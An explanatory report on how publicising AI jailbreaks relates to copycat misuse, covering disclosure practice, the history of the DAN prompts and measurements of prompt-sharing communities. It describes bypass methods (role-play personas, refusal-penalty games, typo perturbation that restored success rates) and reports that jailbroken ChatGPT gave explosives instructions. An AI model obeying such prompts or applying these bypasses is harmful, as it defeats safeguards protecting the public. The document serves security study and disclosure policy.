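# Jailbreak Publicity, Advance Warning to Developers, and Copycat Misuse

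## Jailbreaks, disclosure and what would count as copycat misuse

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them to refuse help with things such as weapons and malware, but people have kept finding ways around the refusals since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Forums and newspapers made some jailbreaks famous, including the DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts. With others, such as many-shot jailbreaking and Skeleton Key, the companies that described them warned other developers before publishing.

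Publicity here means any exposure of a jailbreak to a wide audience, through the press, social media, a forum or an open research paper. The worry is that people who would never have found a jailbreak themselves will read about one, copy it and do harm with it. Whether that happens, and whether warning developers first makes it rarer, are empirical questions, and much of the difficulty is working out what evidence would answer them.

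A jailbreak technique is a general method, and a jailbreak prompt is a ready-made text that uses it, which anybody can paste without understanding why it works. Microsoft described jailbreaks as a group of methods in a June 2024 guide. DAN, for instance, adds instructions to a single message, while Crescendo shifts a conversation towards a forbidden end over several turns. Many jailbreaks work on only one narrow kind of request, but a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a release from a security research nonprofit, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity.

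In Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024), Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said a jailbreak narrows the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. It does not make the model more capable, and an attack on the model alone does not open another user's data or hand over control of the system. Kumari pointed out in *Explained* in November 2026 that the risk grows once a developer connects the model to files and software tools, because a manipulated agent can then take actions as well as give answers.

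People in the field do not all define "jailbreak" the same way. When a researcher claimed a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company told SecurityWeek that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals did not amount to jailbreaking its safety systems. Anthropic said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons. The broader definition above covers both cases, so counts of jailbreaks based on the two definitions cannot be compared.

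### Why models remain open to jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two faults in this training. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards both helpfulness and refusal, and a prompt can set the two against each other so that the model is unlikely to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model can understand a request in an odd form without having learned to refuse it.

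They then built attacks from the two ideas and tried them on leading models of the day, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model before attackers do) and 317 more that they had not seen while designing the attacks. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% overall. This is decent evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't prove the mechanism. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood" and the two-part account as a prominent hypothesis.

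Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models alone would not solve the problem, since the conflict lies in what the training optimises. Later testing fits this argument. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported for the UK AI Security Institute that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). The institute had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, but for some models the labour required rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which Davies attributed to engineering effort.

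That change affects how much publishing a jailbreak helps attackers. If anyone can find the jailbreak in ten minutes, publication saves an attacker only that time. Publication helps more when finding the jailbreak takes a specialist most of a working day, because it gives the method to people who could not have found it themselves, at least until the developer responds.

A jailbreak's success also depends partly on chance. As Microsoft noted, the same input will not always produce the same output, so a prompt that fails once may work later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model and set the more modest aim of making serious jailbreaks hard to develop and finding them before attackers do.

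### Why a fix is not a patch

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the company typically shows the system thousands of requests it should not answer, and the system learns from these to recognise others. This works only in part. The newspaper observed that when a developer closes one loophole, another opens.

The developer can also add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The classifier may still block a prompt that would have worked on the model alone. Testers usually measure the result as an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that get the model to comply with a request it should refuse. Kumari cites an Anthropic test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts in which classifiers reduced that rate from 86% to 4.4%. The drawback is that classifiers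 also block some harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only those requests and not more harmful ones. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Account bans target users rather than individual prompts. Companies monitor use for suspicious patterns and ban those who break the rules. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it keeps customer data for 30 days because it needs the records to study and stop jailbreaks. But a ban normally comes after at least some of the misuse, and companies are wary of banning legitimate users, according to the Indian Express report.

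When a programmer corrects an ordinary software flaw, attacks that depended on it stop working on every updated machine. The law firm Burges Salmon has summarised two OpenAI cases that are useful to compare. In the first, a US government testing centre found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that allowed an attacker to control a session remotely and impersonate the user. The attack chained conventional software flaws with hijacking of the agent, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute tested the biological-weapons safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found over a dozen weaknesses. The remedies were a mixture of product changes, policy enforcement and further classifier training.

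*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, says that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Testers therefore can't confirm that a flaw is fixed; they can only measure how often an attack succeeds. Anthropic's revised classifier for Fable 5 blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. That is a very good result, but it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other techniques. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' disclosure policies, likewise asks how a data scientist could "patch" an AI vulnerability by retraining, and found that 82% of vendors had no disclosure policy specific to AI.

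How quickly developers can fix jailbreaks is disputed. Google has resisted disclosure programmes for jailbreaks because it says fixes need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, disagree, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 repair took less than three weeks, which supports their view for a single technique. Google's position looks stronger for models' general vulnerability to jailbreaks, which nobody has removed.

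Developers may also have reasons to leave a loophole alone. The security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a network if the user presented the job as an authorised security test, and the firm told Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that the loophole was still open weeks later, and pointed out that closing it could also stop companies from testing their own defences.

### What becomes public, and who hears first

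"Publishing a jailbreak" can mean announcing that a jailbreak of some model exists, explaining the general technique, posting a working prompt, or releasing code that produces prompts automatically. Each of these reveals more than the one before and lets readers repeat the result with less skill. This increases discoverability, which is how easily an attacker can obtain or find the technique. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic gives the highest discoverability score to a technique that is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be.

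Wei and colleagues described their strongest attacks in conceptual terms but left out the specific prompts. How much protection this gives depends on the technique. When researchers in Italy found that poetic phrasing got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems, readers learned much of the method just from hearing that poetry worked. A technique that needs many rounds of skilled adjustment is still hard to use after reading a general description.

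Code can also keep generating new prompts after the developer has blocked the old ones. FAR.AI built tools that combine more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Without human steering, random search through the combinations found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Pre-disclosure means telling affected developers about a jailbreak before making it public. The term covers a range of practices, so anyone asking whether it works has to specify at least four things.

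- **Who hears.** The finder may tell one developer, every developer whose models are vulnerable, or a government body as well. Software has a long-standing intermediary in CERT/CC, which since 1988 has taken in reports and brokered fixes across affected vendors, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for AI.
- **How long before publication.** They describe the older software norm as an embargo of a few months. Microsoft promises other AI providers "suitable time", without giving a number.
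- **What the finder withholds.** Publication may leave out the prompts, the harmful answers, the code, or nothing.
- **Whether a fix exists on the day.** An embargo can run out with the jailbreak still working.

*Jailbroken* shows how these combine. Its authors sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic, received acknowledgements, and then published without the strongest prompts while the problems were still unsolved. That is pre-disclosure, but it is very different from a case in which every affected company has a tested classifier running before anyone else is told. A private report that never leads to publication is not pre-disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that non-disclosure agreements in some bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for finding flaws) keep reports private in this way, because participants need consent to publish even resolved findings.

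### The links in a copycat claim

Copycat misuse is harmful use of a jailbreak by someone who learned it from publicity and would not otherwise have done the harm. To establish a case, an investigator has to show that:

1. someone saw the publicity;
2. that person copied the jailbreak;
3. it worked;
4. the purpose was harmful;
5. the harm would not have happened otherwise.

View counts help indicate how many people were exposed to a jailbreak, but they can't link a particular reader to a particular attempt. Forum posts can show copying, particularly when the same distinctive wording reappears after an article or a popular thread. This evidence needs careful interpretation because people also find techniques independently, and some keep them private so that developers won't close the loophole. Still, good records often make it possible to trace copying back to exposure.

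A forum post boasting that a copied jailbreak worked is poor evidence that it did. Someone has to see what the model produced, on the version running at the time. Even if the model complied, its answer may not have been useful. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, without scoring its accuracy, so a high attack success rate can include many useless answers. Purpose is even harder to tell from a post, because the people who try a newly famous jailbreak include security researchers, journalists and bored teenagers, and their prompts can look identical to a criminal's.

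The last link is the counterfactual, which turns on capability gain, or how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* illustrates this with attacks that flood a website with traffic. A jailbroken model might help with one, but black-market services already sell them, so the jailbreak may not leave the attacker any better off. The comparison also includes other AI models. FAR.AI observed that an attacker refused by one model can move to another, and the alternatives include openly released models, whose safeguards users can remove.

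### A worked example of displacement

Displacement is a switch from one jailbreak to another that leaves total misuse unchanged. It can make publicity look far more harmful than it is, as the following invented figures show. Suppose a newspaper describes a technique that works on service A but not on service B, a similar chatbot with similar users. Both companies count jailbreak attempts per 100,000 conversations in the month before the article and the month after.

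| Attempts per 100,000 conversations (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Service A, publicised technique | 2 | 20 | +18 |
| Service A, all other techniques | 198 | 185 | −13 |
| Service A, all jailbreak attempts | 200 | 205 | +5 |
| Service B, all jailbreak attempts | 200 | 204 | +4 |

Jailbreak attempts of all kinds on service A rose by only 5, because the publicized technique gained 18 uses while other techniques lost 13. At least 13 of the 18 extra uses are therefore displacement, meaning that people who were going to attempt a jailbreak anyway used the one in the news. A headline could still truthfully report a tenfold rise in the use of that technique.

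Attempts on service B rose by 4 per 100,000 conversations although the technique does not work there, so service A would presumably have gained about 4 without the article. That leaves (205 − 200) − (204 − 200) = 1 attempt per 100,000 conversations to attribute to the coverage. On this reading, displacement accounts for 17 of the 18 extra uses, since the 4 additional attempts would have come anyway by some other method.

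The calculation assumes that the two services would have moved in parallel without the article, and that the article did not affect service B. If readers also tried jailbreaks on B, the coverage caused some of B's rise and the answer of 1 is too low. If B's would-be attackers moved to A because the technique worked there, the answer is too high. The calculation also assumes that detection stayed constant. A company that has just read about a technique may build a detector for it, and then part of the jump from 2 to 20 comes only from better counting. And because the figures are rates, a rush of ordinary new users would lower them even if the number of attempts held steady.

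A more serious problem is that the figures measure attempts. Treating a switch between techniques as harmless assumes that the new technique succeeds about as often as the ones it replaced and doesn't give access to anything worse. If it works twice as often, misuse can grow while attempts stay flat. Any attempts that switching doesn't account for may equally well come from curious readers with no harmful purpose.

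Noise can also hide a small remainder. If attempts were independent, each service would need roughly 320 million conversations a month before a remainder of 1 per 100,000 was two standard errors from zero. The true requirement is higher because real attempts cluster, with one determined user making many. The jump from 2 to 20, however, would stand out with only 100,000 conversations a month.

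## How the DAN prompts spread in 2022 and 2023

A student posted the first DAN prompt on Reddit in December 2022, where OpenAI's staff and anyone hoping to misuse ChatGPT could read it at the same time. It circulated mainly on Reddit for about seven weeks, then got a burst of newspaper coverage in February 2023. That sequence makes DAN a good case for studying whether publicity spreads a jailbreak.

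### From a forum game to numbered versions

People were bypassing ChatGPT's refusals before DAN existed. On 4 December 2022, days after the chatbot's release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog about doing this as a game and offered tips. Users of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT were also sharing ways to make it play characters, including a teenage "mean girl".

Those exchanges inspired Walker, a 22-year-old student who gave only his first name, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). His prompt told ChatGPT to play a character that ignored the usual rules. He posted the results in December as walkerspider. The post rose to the top of the forum, and other users copied and built on the trick.

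Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, instead credits another user, Seabout, with the first instructional guide, on 15 December. But the wording it prints opens just like the prompt that the Post attributes to walkerspider. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, also interviewed Walker as DAN's originator, and the games site Kotaku names him too, so his claim is better supported. Kotaku's copy of his screenshot shows the date 14 December, but ChatGPT may have invented that date, since Kotaku says the trick got the model to state a wrong one.

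Know Your Meme gives dates for several of the later versions, and Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* covers the versions from early February.

| Date | Version | Posted by | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 14–15 December 2022 | Original DAN | walkerspider (disputed) | Kotaku; Know Your Meme |
| 16 December 2022 | DAN 2.0 | AfSchool | Know Your Meme |
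| 9 January 2023 | DAN 3.0 | David Blunk | Know Your Meme |
| 4 February 2023 | DAN 5.0 | SessionGloomy | Know Your Meme; Vice |
| 7 February 2023 | DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN") | Not named | Vice |

All of these dates are second-hand. Both sources date DAN 5.0, the version that went viral, to 4 February, but Kotaku's *Oh no ChatGPT AI has been jailbroken to be more reckless* (2023) embeds a 3 February tweet about a "new jailbreak". A time-zone difference could explain the one-day gap, or the tweet may refer to an earlier prompt.

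The press began covering DAN within days of DAN 5.0's release. Tangermann, in *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*, credited CNBC with spotting DAN first and described SAM as released that day, so CNBC's article appeared no later than about 7 February. It appeared no earlier than 4 February, because it described the points system that DAN 5.0 introduced. Vice's report followed on 7 February, Getahun's interviews on 12 February, and the Post's long feature in the middle of the month.

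### Why DAN was easy to copy

The DAN prompt was a paragraph or so of ordinary English, and ChatGPT was free on the web, so people could try the prompt by copying and pasting it. Walker told Getahun that the original took him about an hour and a half of testing, but later users didn't have to repeat that work.

The format also made good screenshots. Early versions asked ChatGPT to answer each question twice, once normally and once as DAN, so a single image could show the refusal next to the forbidden answer. Many of the answers were funny. DAN blamed the CIA for Kennedy's assassination and predicted to the minute when machines would outgrow human control. Readers who saw a screenshot could try the prompt at once and post their own.

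In an experiment described in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), researchers asked people to write jailbreaks. In the "Expert" groups, 41 participants (95.3%) imitated existing prompts to some degree, often reusing names such as DAN. The experiment doesn't show whether the participants had first learned of DAN on a forum, in a newspaper or from a friend.

Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student, made jailbreak prompts even easier to copy by setting up Jailbreak Chat, a website where he collected prompts from Reddit and other forums. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* that visitors could add jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked. People who wanted a working prompt no longer had to follow forum threads to find the current version.

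### How versions failed and users replaced them

Within days of the first post, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even when playing DAN. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the result under the next version number. According to Know Your Meme, they noticed that particular words in the prompt tended to make ChatGPT drop the character. Walker told the Post that by February, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0 added a game in which the character lost points for each refusal.

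Even that version met resistance almost immediately. On 6 February, forum users wondered whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to stop responding to the name DAN. When Vice tried it, apparently the next day, ChatGPT still adopted the persona but refused both forbidden requests the reporter describes.

Users assumed that OpenAI was closing each loophole as they found it, but the company did not confirm this. At least some of the failures have more ordinary explanations. OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, had said in December that the company was updating the model weekly. *Interrogating AI* (Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng, 2024) describes an update on 9 January that put significant new restrictions on requests and answers generally. Chance also played a part. *Jailbreak Trick Breaks ChatGPT Content Safeguards*, a summary on the security-research site SoS-VO, reports that CNBC found DAN worked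 only some of the time.

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) tested several DAN versions together and found that older ones did much worse, a difference that chance doesn't explain. DAN 5.0 succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts, while the newest version succeeded every time. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had gradually learned to block the older patterns. If so, the blocking worked on individual prompts but did little to protect ChatGPT overall, because users could easily find a replacement on a forum.

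### Whether the press spread DAN

The DAN prompts were already popular before CNBC's article, which contradicts the strong version of the claim that journalists made an obscure trick popular. By then, a forum post about DAN had been top-ranked, different people had written several numbered versions, and users had done a good deal of copying. In early February, the newsletter Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT Into Breaking Its Own Content* described r/ChatGPT as having turned into one big crowdsourced project to make the chatbot misbehave.

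Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng collected 10,866 posts from the forum up to 9 January 2023, nearly a month before the press coverage, and read a random sample of 372. In 27 of these, users were tricking ChatGPT, mostly to get past its restrictions. That suggests roughly 800 such posts in the whole collection, with a sampling range of about 500 to 1,100. Users asked ChatGPT outright to drop its restrictions in only 14 of the 27. The study discusses DAN as a method within this group, so DAN posts probably numbered in the low hundreds at most.

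It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that coverage brought DAN to many people who would never have opened the forum. The Post says that Walker's original post did not attract wide attention because ChatGPT had yet to reach the mainstream. According to Know Your Meme, a tweet celebrating DAN on 26 January got fewer than ten likes, while one by Justine Moore about DAN 5.0 on 5 February got almost 7,300 in a day. But Moore's tweet came one day after DAN 5.0 appeared on Reddit, and probably before most of the press had noticed, so its popularity looks more like a forum post going viral than an effect of newspaper coverage.

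Settling the matter would take a count of DAN's use that runs through January and February 2023. No such series has turned up, whether of posts, forum membership, searches or activity in code repositories, although one may exist. The nearest candidates all fall short:

- Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng's collection stops on 9 January, so it has a "before" and no "after".
- Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, have jailbreak prompts from r/ChatGPT only from February onwards, so for that forum they have the "after" and no "before".
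- SoS-VO relays a CNBC figure of more than 200,000 subscribers for a forum "devoted to" DAN. This is a single third-hand number, and it probably refers to r/ChatGPT as a whole.
- Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, charts Google searches for ChatGPT and for AI generally, but not for DAN.

The dates in the collection by Shen and colleagues could make the effect of press coverage on DAN's spread look larger than it was, because part of the apparent jump comes from where and when they were looking. They first saw the basic DAN family on 8 January, in a smaller forum for sharing prompts, and then saw variants on other forums and on the chat service Discord from 9 February, just after the first articles. But DAN had been on r/ChatGPT since December, before their jailbreak data for that forum began.

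ChatGPT's growth complicates any comparison. The chatbot averaged about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than double the December level, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). If a constant share of users had tried DAN, the number trying it would have more than doubled in a month even if no articles had been written about it.

A researcher could probably still build the missing daily series of DAN posts from Reddit archives, because DAN's wording is distinctive. They would have to count DAN posts as a share of all posts, to allow for growth in overall posting. Even then, a daily count could not reliably separate the effects of the new version, the viral tweet and the first major article, which all appeared within about three days. Comparing communities that linked to the articles with those that linked only to Reddit would be more informative.

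### What users said they wanted

The people who wrote the DAN prompts mostly said they were motivated by curiosity, fun and annoyance with the restrictions. Walker wanted to see whether he could get around the limits and show that they weren't very strict. He told Getahun that he had meant DAN to be neutral, unlike the deliberately "evil" characters on the forum, and that the filters were blocking some things they shouldn't. Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, talked about the "fun side" of breaking rules, which he compared to work in cybersecurity.

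SessionGloomy said he wanted to see how popular his post would be compared with those of other DAN authors. In a later interview with Pero, in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, he again said he had wanted to become one of the DAN creators, and described jailbreaking as a response to "censorship" by OpenAI. Publicity could encourage people with these aims to write new jailbreaks as well as copy old ones, because the audience is part of the reward. Yet he also told Getahun that he was working on a version so extreme that he might not release it, so attention was not all he cared about.

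Politics was another motive. The person who wrote DAN 6.0 told Vice that he disliked the "sociopolitical biases" built into ChatGPT and wanted to make them easier to see. He said he also hoped to help programmers improve the system by exposing its failures. Vice disputed the complaint about bias, arguing that the filters existed to stop the model from promoting hateful speech and conspiracy theories. Both views help explain why much of the DAN output that users posted consisted of slurs, conspiracy theories and endorsements of violence.

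Some users did ask for dangerous instructions. Shashank Pandey, a 16-year-old who wrote his own jailbreaks, told Pero that he did it for fun and thought it acceptable to ask about bombs out of curiosity, but he was hesitant about somebody actually building one. Sexual content hardly features in the interviews, but this is weak evidence of how common it was, because people may not volunteer it to a reporter. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng's sample is also a poor guide, because they replaced posts that they considered "not safe for work".

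These accounts come mainly from people who wrote prompts and were willing to talk, but copycat misuse concerns the much larger group who pasted them. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of a more ordinary group of users, though it isn't about DAN. Participants gave three reasons for jailbreaking about equally often: exploring the system's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and looking for specific information (120). The last reason could include both asking a blocked medical question and seeking help with a crime.

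### Documented harm and OpenAI's response

No source found for this report traces a crime, an injury or a financial loss to someone who copied DAN. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the Post's article under an incident about users easily bypassing ChatGPT's filters, with no victim identified. Tom's Guide wrote at the time, in *ChatGPT's evil twin 'DAN' shows the dark side of AI*, that it was difficult to say how dangerous DAN was.

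DAN's design gives some reason to expect little serious harm. Versions of the prompt told ChatGPT to present unverified information or make things up instead of refusing, which is a poor way to get working instructions. Pero reports that a later version, DAN Heavy, could pose as a Russian hacker and produce nonsense that looked like malware. He also saw ChatGPT give instructions for making explosives, but does not report whether they were accurate. By then, security researchers had described criminals using a simple script to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards, but Pero does not connect that script to DAN. The lack of a case traced to DAN is weak evidence that it did little serious harm, because a criminal who had used it would have little reason to mention it.

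OpenAI said almost nothing about DAN itself and declined to comment to Vice and the Post. By April 2023 it was discussing jailbreaks in general. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did. But it would warn, suspend or ban those who kept submitting prompts that broke its policies. Its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason OpenAI released its models. He added that the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of testers.

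Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people were jailbreaking ChatGPT because the company had not yet worked out how to give them enough control over the chatbot's behaviour. He expected the need for jailbreaks to shrink as OpenAI solved that problem. His explanation fits the complaints from DAN's creators that ChatGPT was too restricted, but more permissive settings would not have satisfied SessionGloomy, who wanted to beat the filters and see how many people noticed.

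## What measurements of prompt-sharing communities found

Most of what people know about DAN comes from interviews and a few famous posts. Shen and colleagues instead collected shared prompts of all kinds from 14 places online. They published a first version in August 2023 and presented the final one at ACM CCS, a computer security conference, in 2024. The final version covers December 2022 to December 2023, so its test results describe old models. Later researchers have reused the collection, called JailbreakHub.

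### Collecting and grouping the prompts

The researchers collected prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups joined through an invitation link), three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. In two of the Reddit forums, they took posts that users had tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". In the third, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, they treated every post as a candidate. To find the Discord servers, they checked the 20 largest in a public directory that mentioned ChatGPT and kept those with channels for sharing prompts. They then used software to extract the prompts based on the standard formats people used to post them, and reviewed the results by hand.

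This produced 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks.

| Platform | Jailbreak prompts | Largest source |
|---|---:|---|
| Reddit | 425 | r/ChatGPTJailbreak (225) |
| Discord | 469 | "ChatGPT" server (214) |
| Websites | 509 | FlowGPT (405) |
| Existing datasets | 2 | AwesomeChatGPTPrompts (2) |

Most prompts counted as jailbreaks because the people sharing them had labelled them that way. As a check, three people independently classified 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). Their agreement doesn't directly measure how often the users' labels were right.

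Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) were less satisfied with the labels when they collected examples to train a jailbreak detector for *JailbreaksOverTime*. They started with 3,219 JailbreakHub entries marked as jailbreaks. (The JailbreakHub paper reports only 1,405, so the two teams evidently counted different things.) Removing duplicates left 2,674, of which they confirmed only about 900 as universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable text that a person can combine with any harmful request. They discarded 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT, most of them long role-play stories written to get explicit content out of a model. Such a story can still be a jailbreak in the broad sense, but people can't reuse it for unrelated harmful requests, such as questions about malware.

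Shen and colleagues sorted their 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 "communities", which are clusters of similar texts, not groups of people. They compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which was true of about one pair in 220. They then used an algorithm to look for sets of prompts with many links to each other and few to the rest.

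The method compares wording, so the same trick rewritten in new words would probably end up in a different cluster. The 131 clusters are therefore families of similar text, and there may be far fewer techniques behind them. The clusters are still good evidence of copying, because the average jailbreak was 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and people who write texts of that length independently rarely produce such similar wording.

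About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters reached two sources and two accounts over 42 days, while the larger ones reached seven sources and 24 accounts over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that prompts spread when they work, because people share successful prompts and write variants of them. Their tests only weakly support this. On the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, prompts from the large clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time, and a sample from the small ones succeeded 64.4% of the time. Because the difference is so small, something else must explain most of the variation in how far prompts spread. Luck, a catchy name and an early popular post are plausible explanations, but the study did not test them.

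### Who posted the prompts and where they went

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which (79%) shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, sharing nine each on average. The most active, a Discord user, shared 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023 and soon adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

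The 28 accounts together posted about 250 prompts, less than a fifth of the total, so occasional contributors supplied most of the collection. The persistent accounts may still have been disproportionately important, because people who have been writing jailbreaks for months are well placed to produce a working version after a developer blocks the old one. The study does not trace how many others copied from them.

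New families of prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. Those that began on Discord spread more slowly. One family, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay may have been because people posting the prompts asked others, in comments on Discord, not to share them on public platforms, where they might be detected. A prompt like this could circulate on Discord for months before OpenAI had an easy chance to see it.

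The researchers also report that Reddit and Discord together supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts until August 2023. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues attribute this shift to people starting to package prompts and models together on websites and to use the forums more for promotion.

This apparent shift may not mean that the same people moved. The data for the other two websites end by June 2023, so the later website prompts all come from FlowGPT, the site whose role-play stories Piet and colleagues excluded. Two of the large clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, both after May 2023. When the researchers combined a prompt from one of these clusters with a question about campaign emails, ChatGPT refused, saying its only purpose was to satisfy men's desires. Much of the apparent shift may therefore be the growth of sexual role-play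 on FlowGPT. The researchers raised the issue with FlowGPT, whose security team began an investigation.

### How often the prompts worked

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's policy prohibited and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and asked a model each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples. An answer counted as a success if it answered the question, with specific steps where the question called for them. This standard is stricter than accepting any on-topic reply, but an answer could meet it and still be wrong.

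The dates in the table are those of the tested version for the two OpenAI models and of release for the others.

| Model | Date | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| ChatGLM | 19 March 2023 | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 30 March 2023 | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
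| Dolly | 12 April 2023 | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 7 June 2023 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |

The averages understate the jailbreaks' effect on questions the models normally refused, because the prohibited list also included questions about political lobbying and legal and financial advice, which the models mostly answered anyway. ChatGPT answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak and 89.6% with one. Jailbreaks had a much larger effect where the model normally refused, raising the success rate from 0.7% to 63.2% for fraud and from 8.7% to 64.0% for malware.

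Obscure prompts could be as effective as famous ones, so a developer that watched only the prompts in the news would have missed effective ones. Of 129 prompts sampled from the smaller clusters, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time on ChatGPT. Eight of the 16 came from Discord and only two from Reddit.

The researchers then repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5.

| GPT-3.5 version | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best | Small clusters, average | Small clusters, best |
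|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The public prompts worked about as well in June as in March, but most had stopped working by November. The November model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the blocked prompts, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text rather than to the question. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

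The researchers easily got around that safeguard by introducing typing errors into 10% of the words, which brought the best success rate back up from 47.7% to 85.7%. Public posting thus gave OpenAI plenty of text to learn from, but it also gave users prompts they could alter slightly and reuse.

It is unclear whether the study prompted the change. Its first version came out between the June and November releases, and the researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, had acknowledged the report. OpenAI could equally have collected the same prompts from Reddit.

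Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. That is how long people could find the prompt, not necessarily how long it worked on the current model. The November results suggest that many prompts stay online after they stop working.

### Posts are a poor measure of use

JailbreakHub records the prompts people posted, but almost nothing about who used them or for what. For example, the 225 prompts collected from r/ChatGPTJailbreak came from 183 accounts, fewer than 2% of the forum's roughly 13,500 members. The other members may have used the prompts every day, or joined out of curiosity and never returned.

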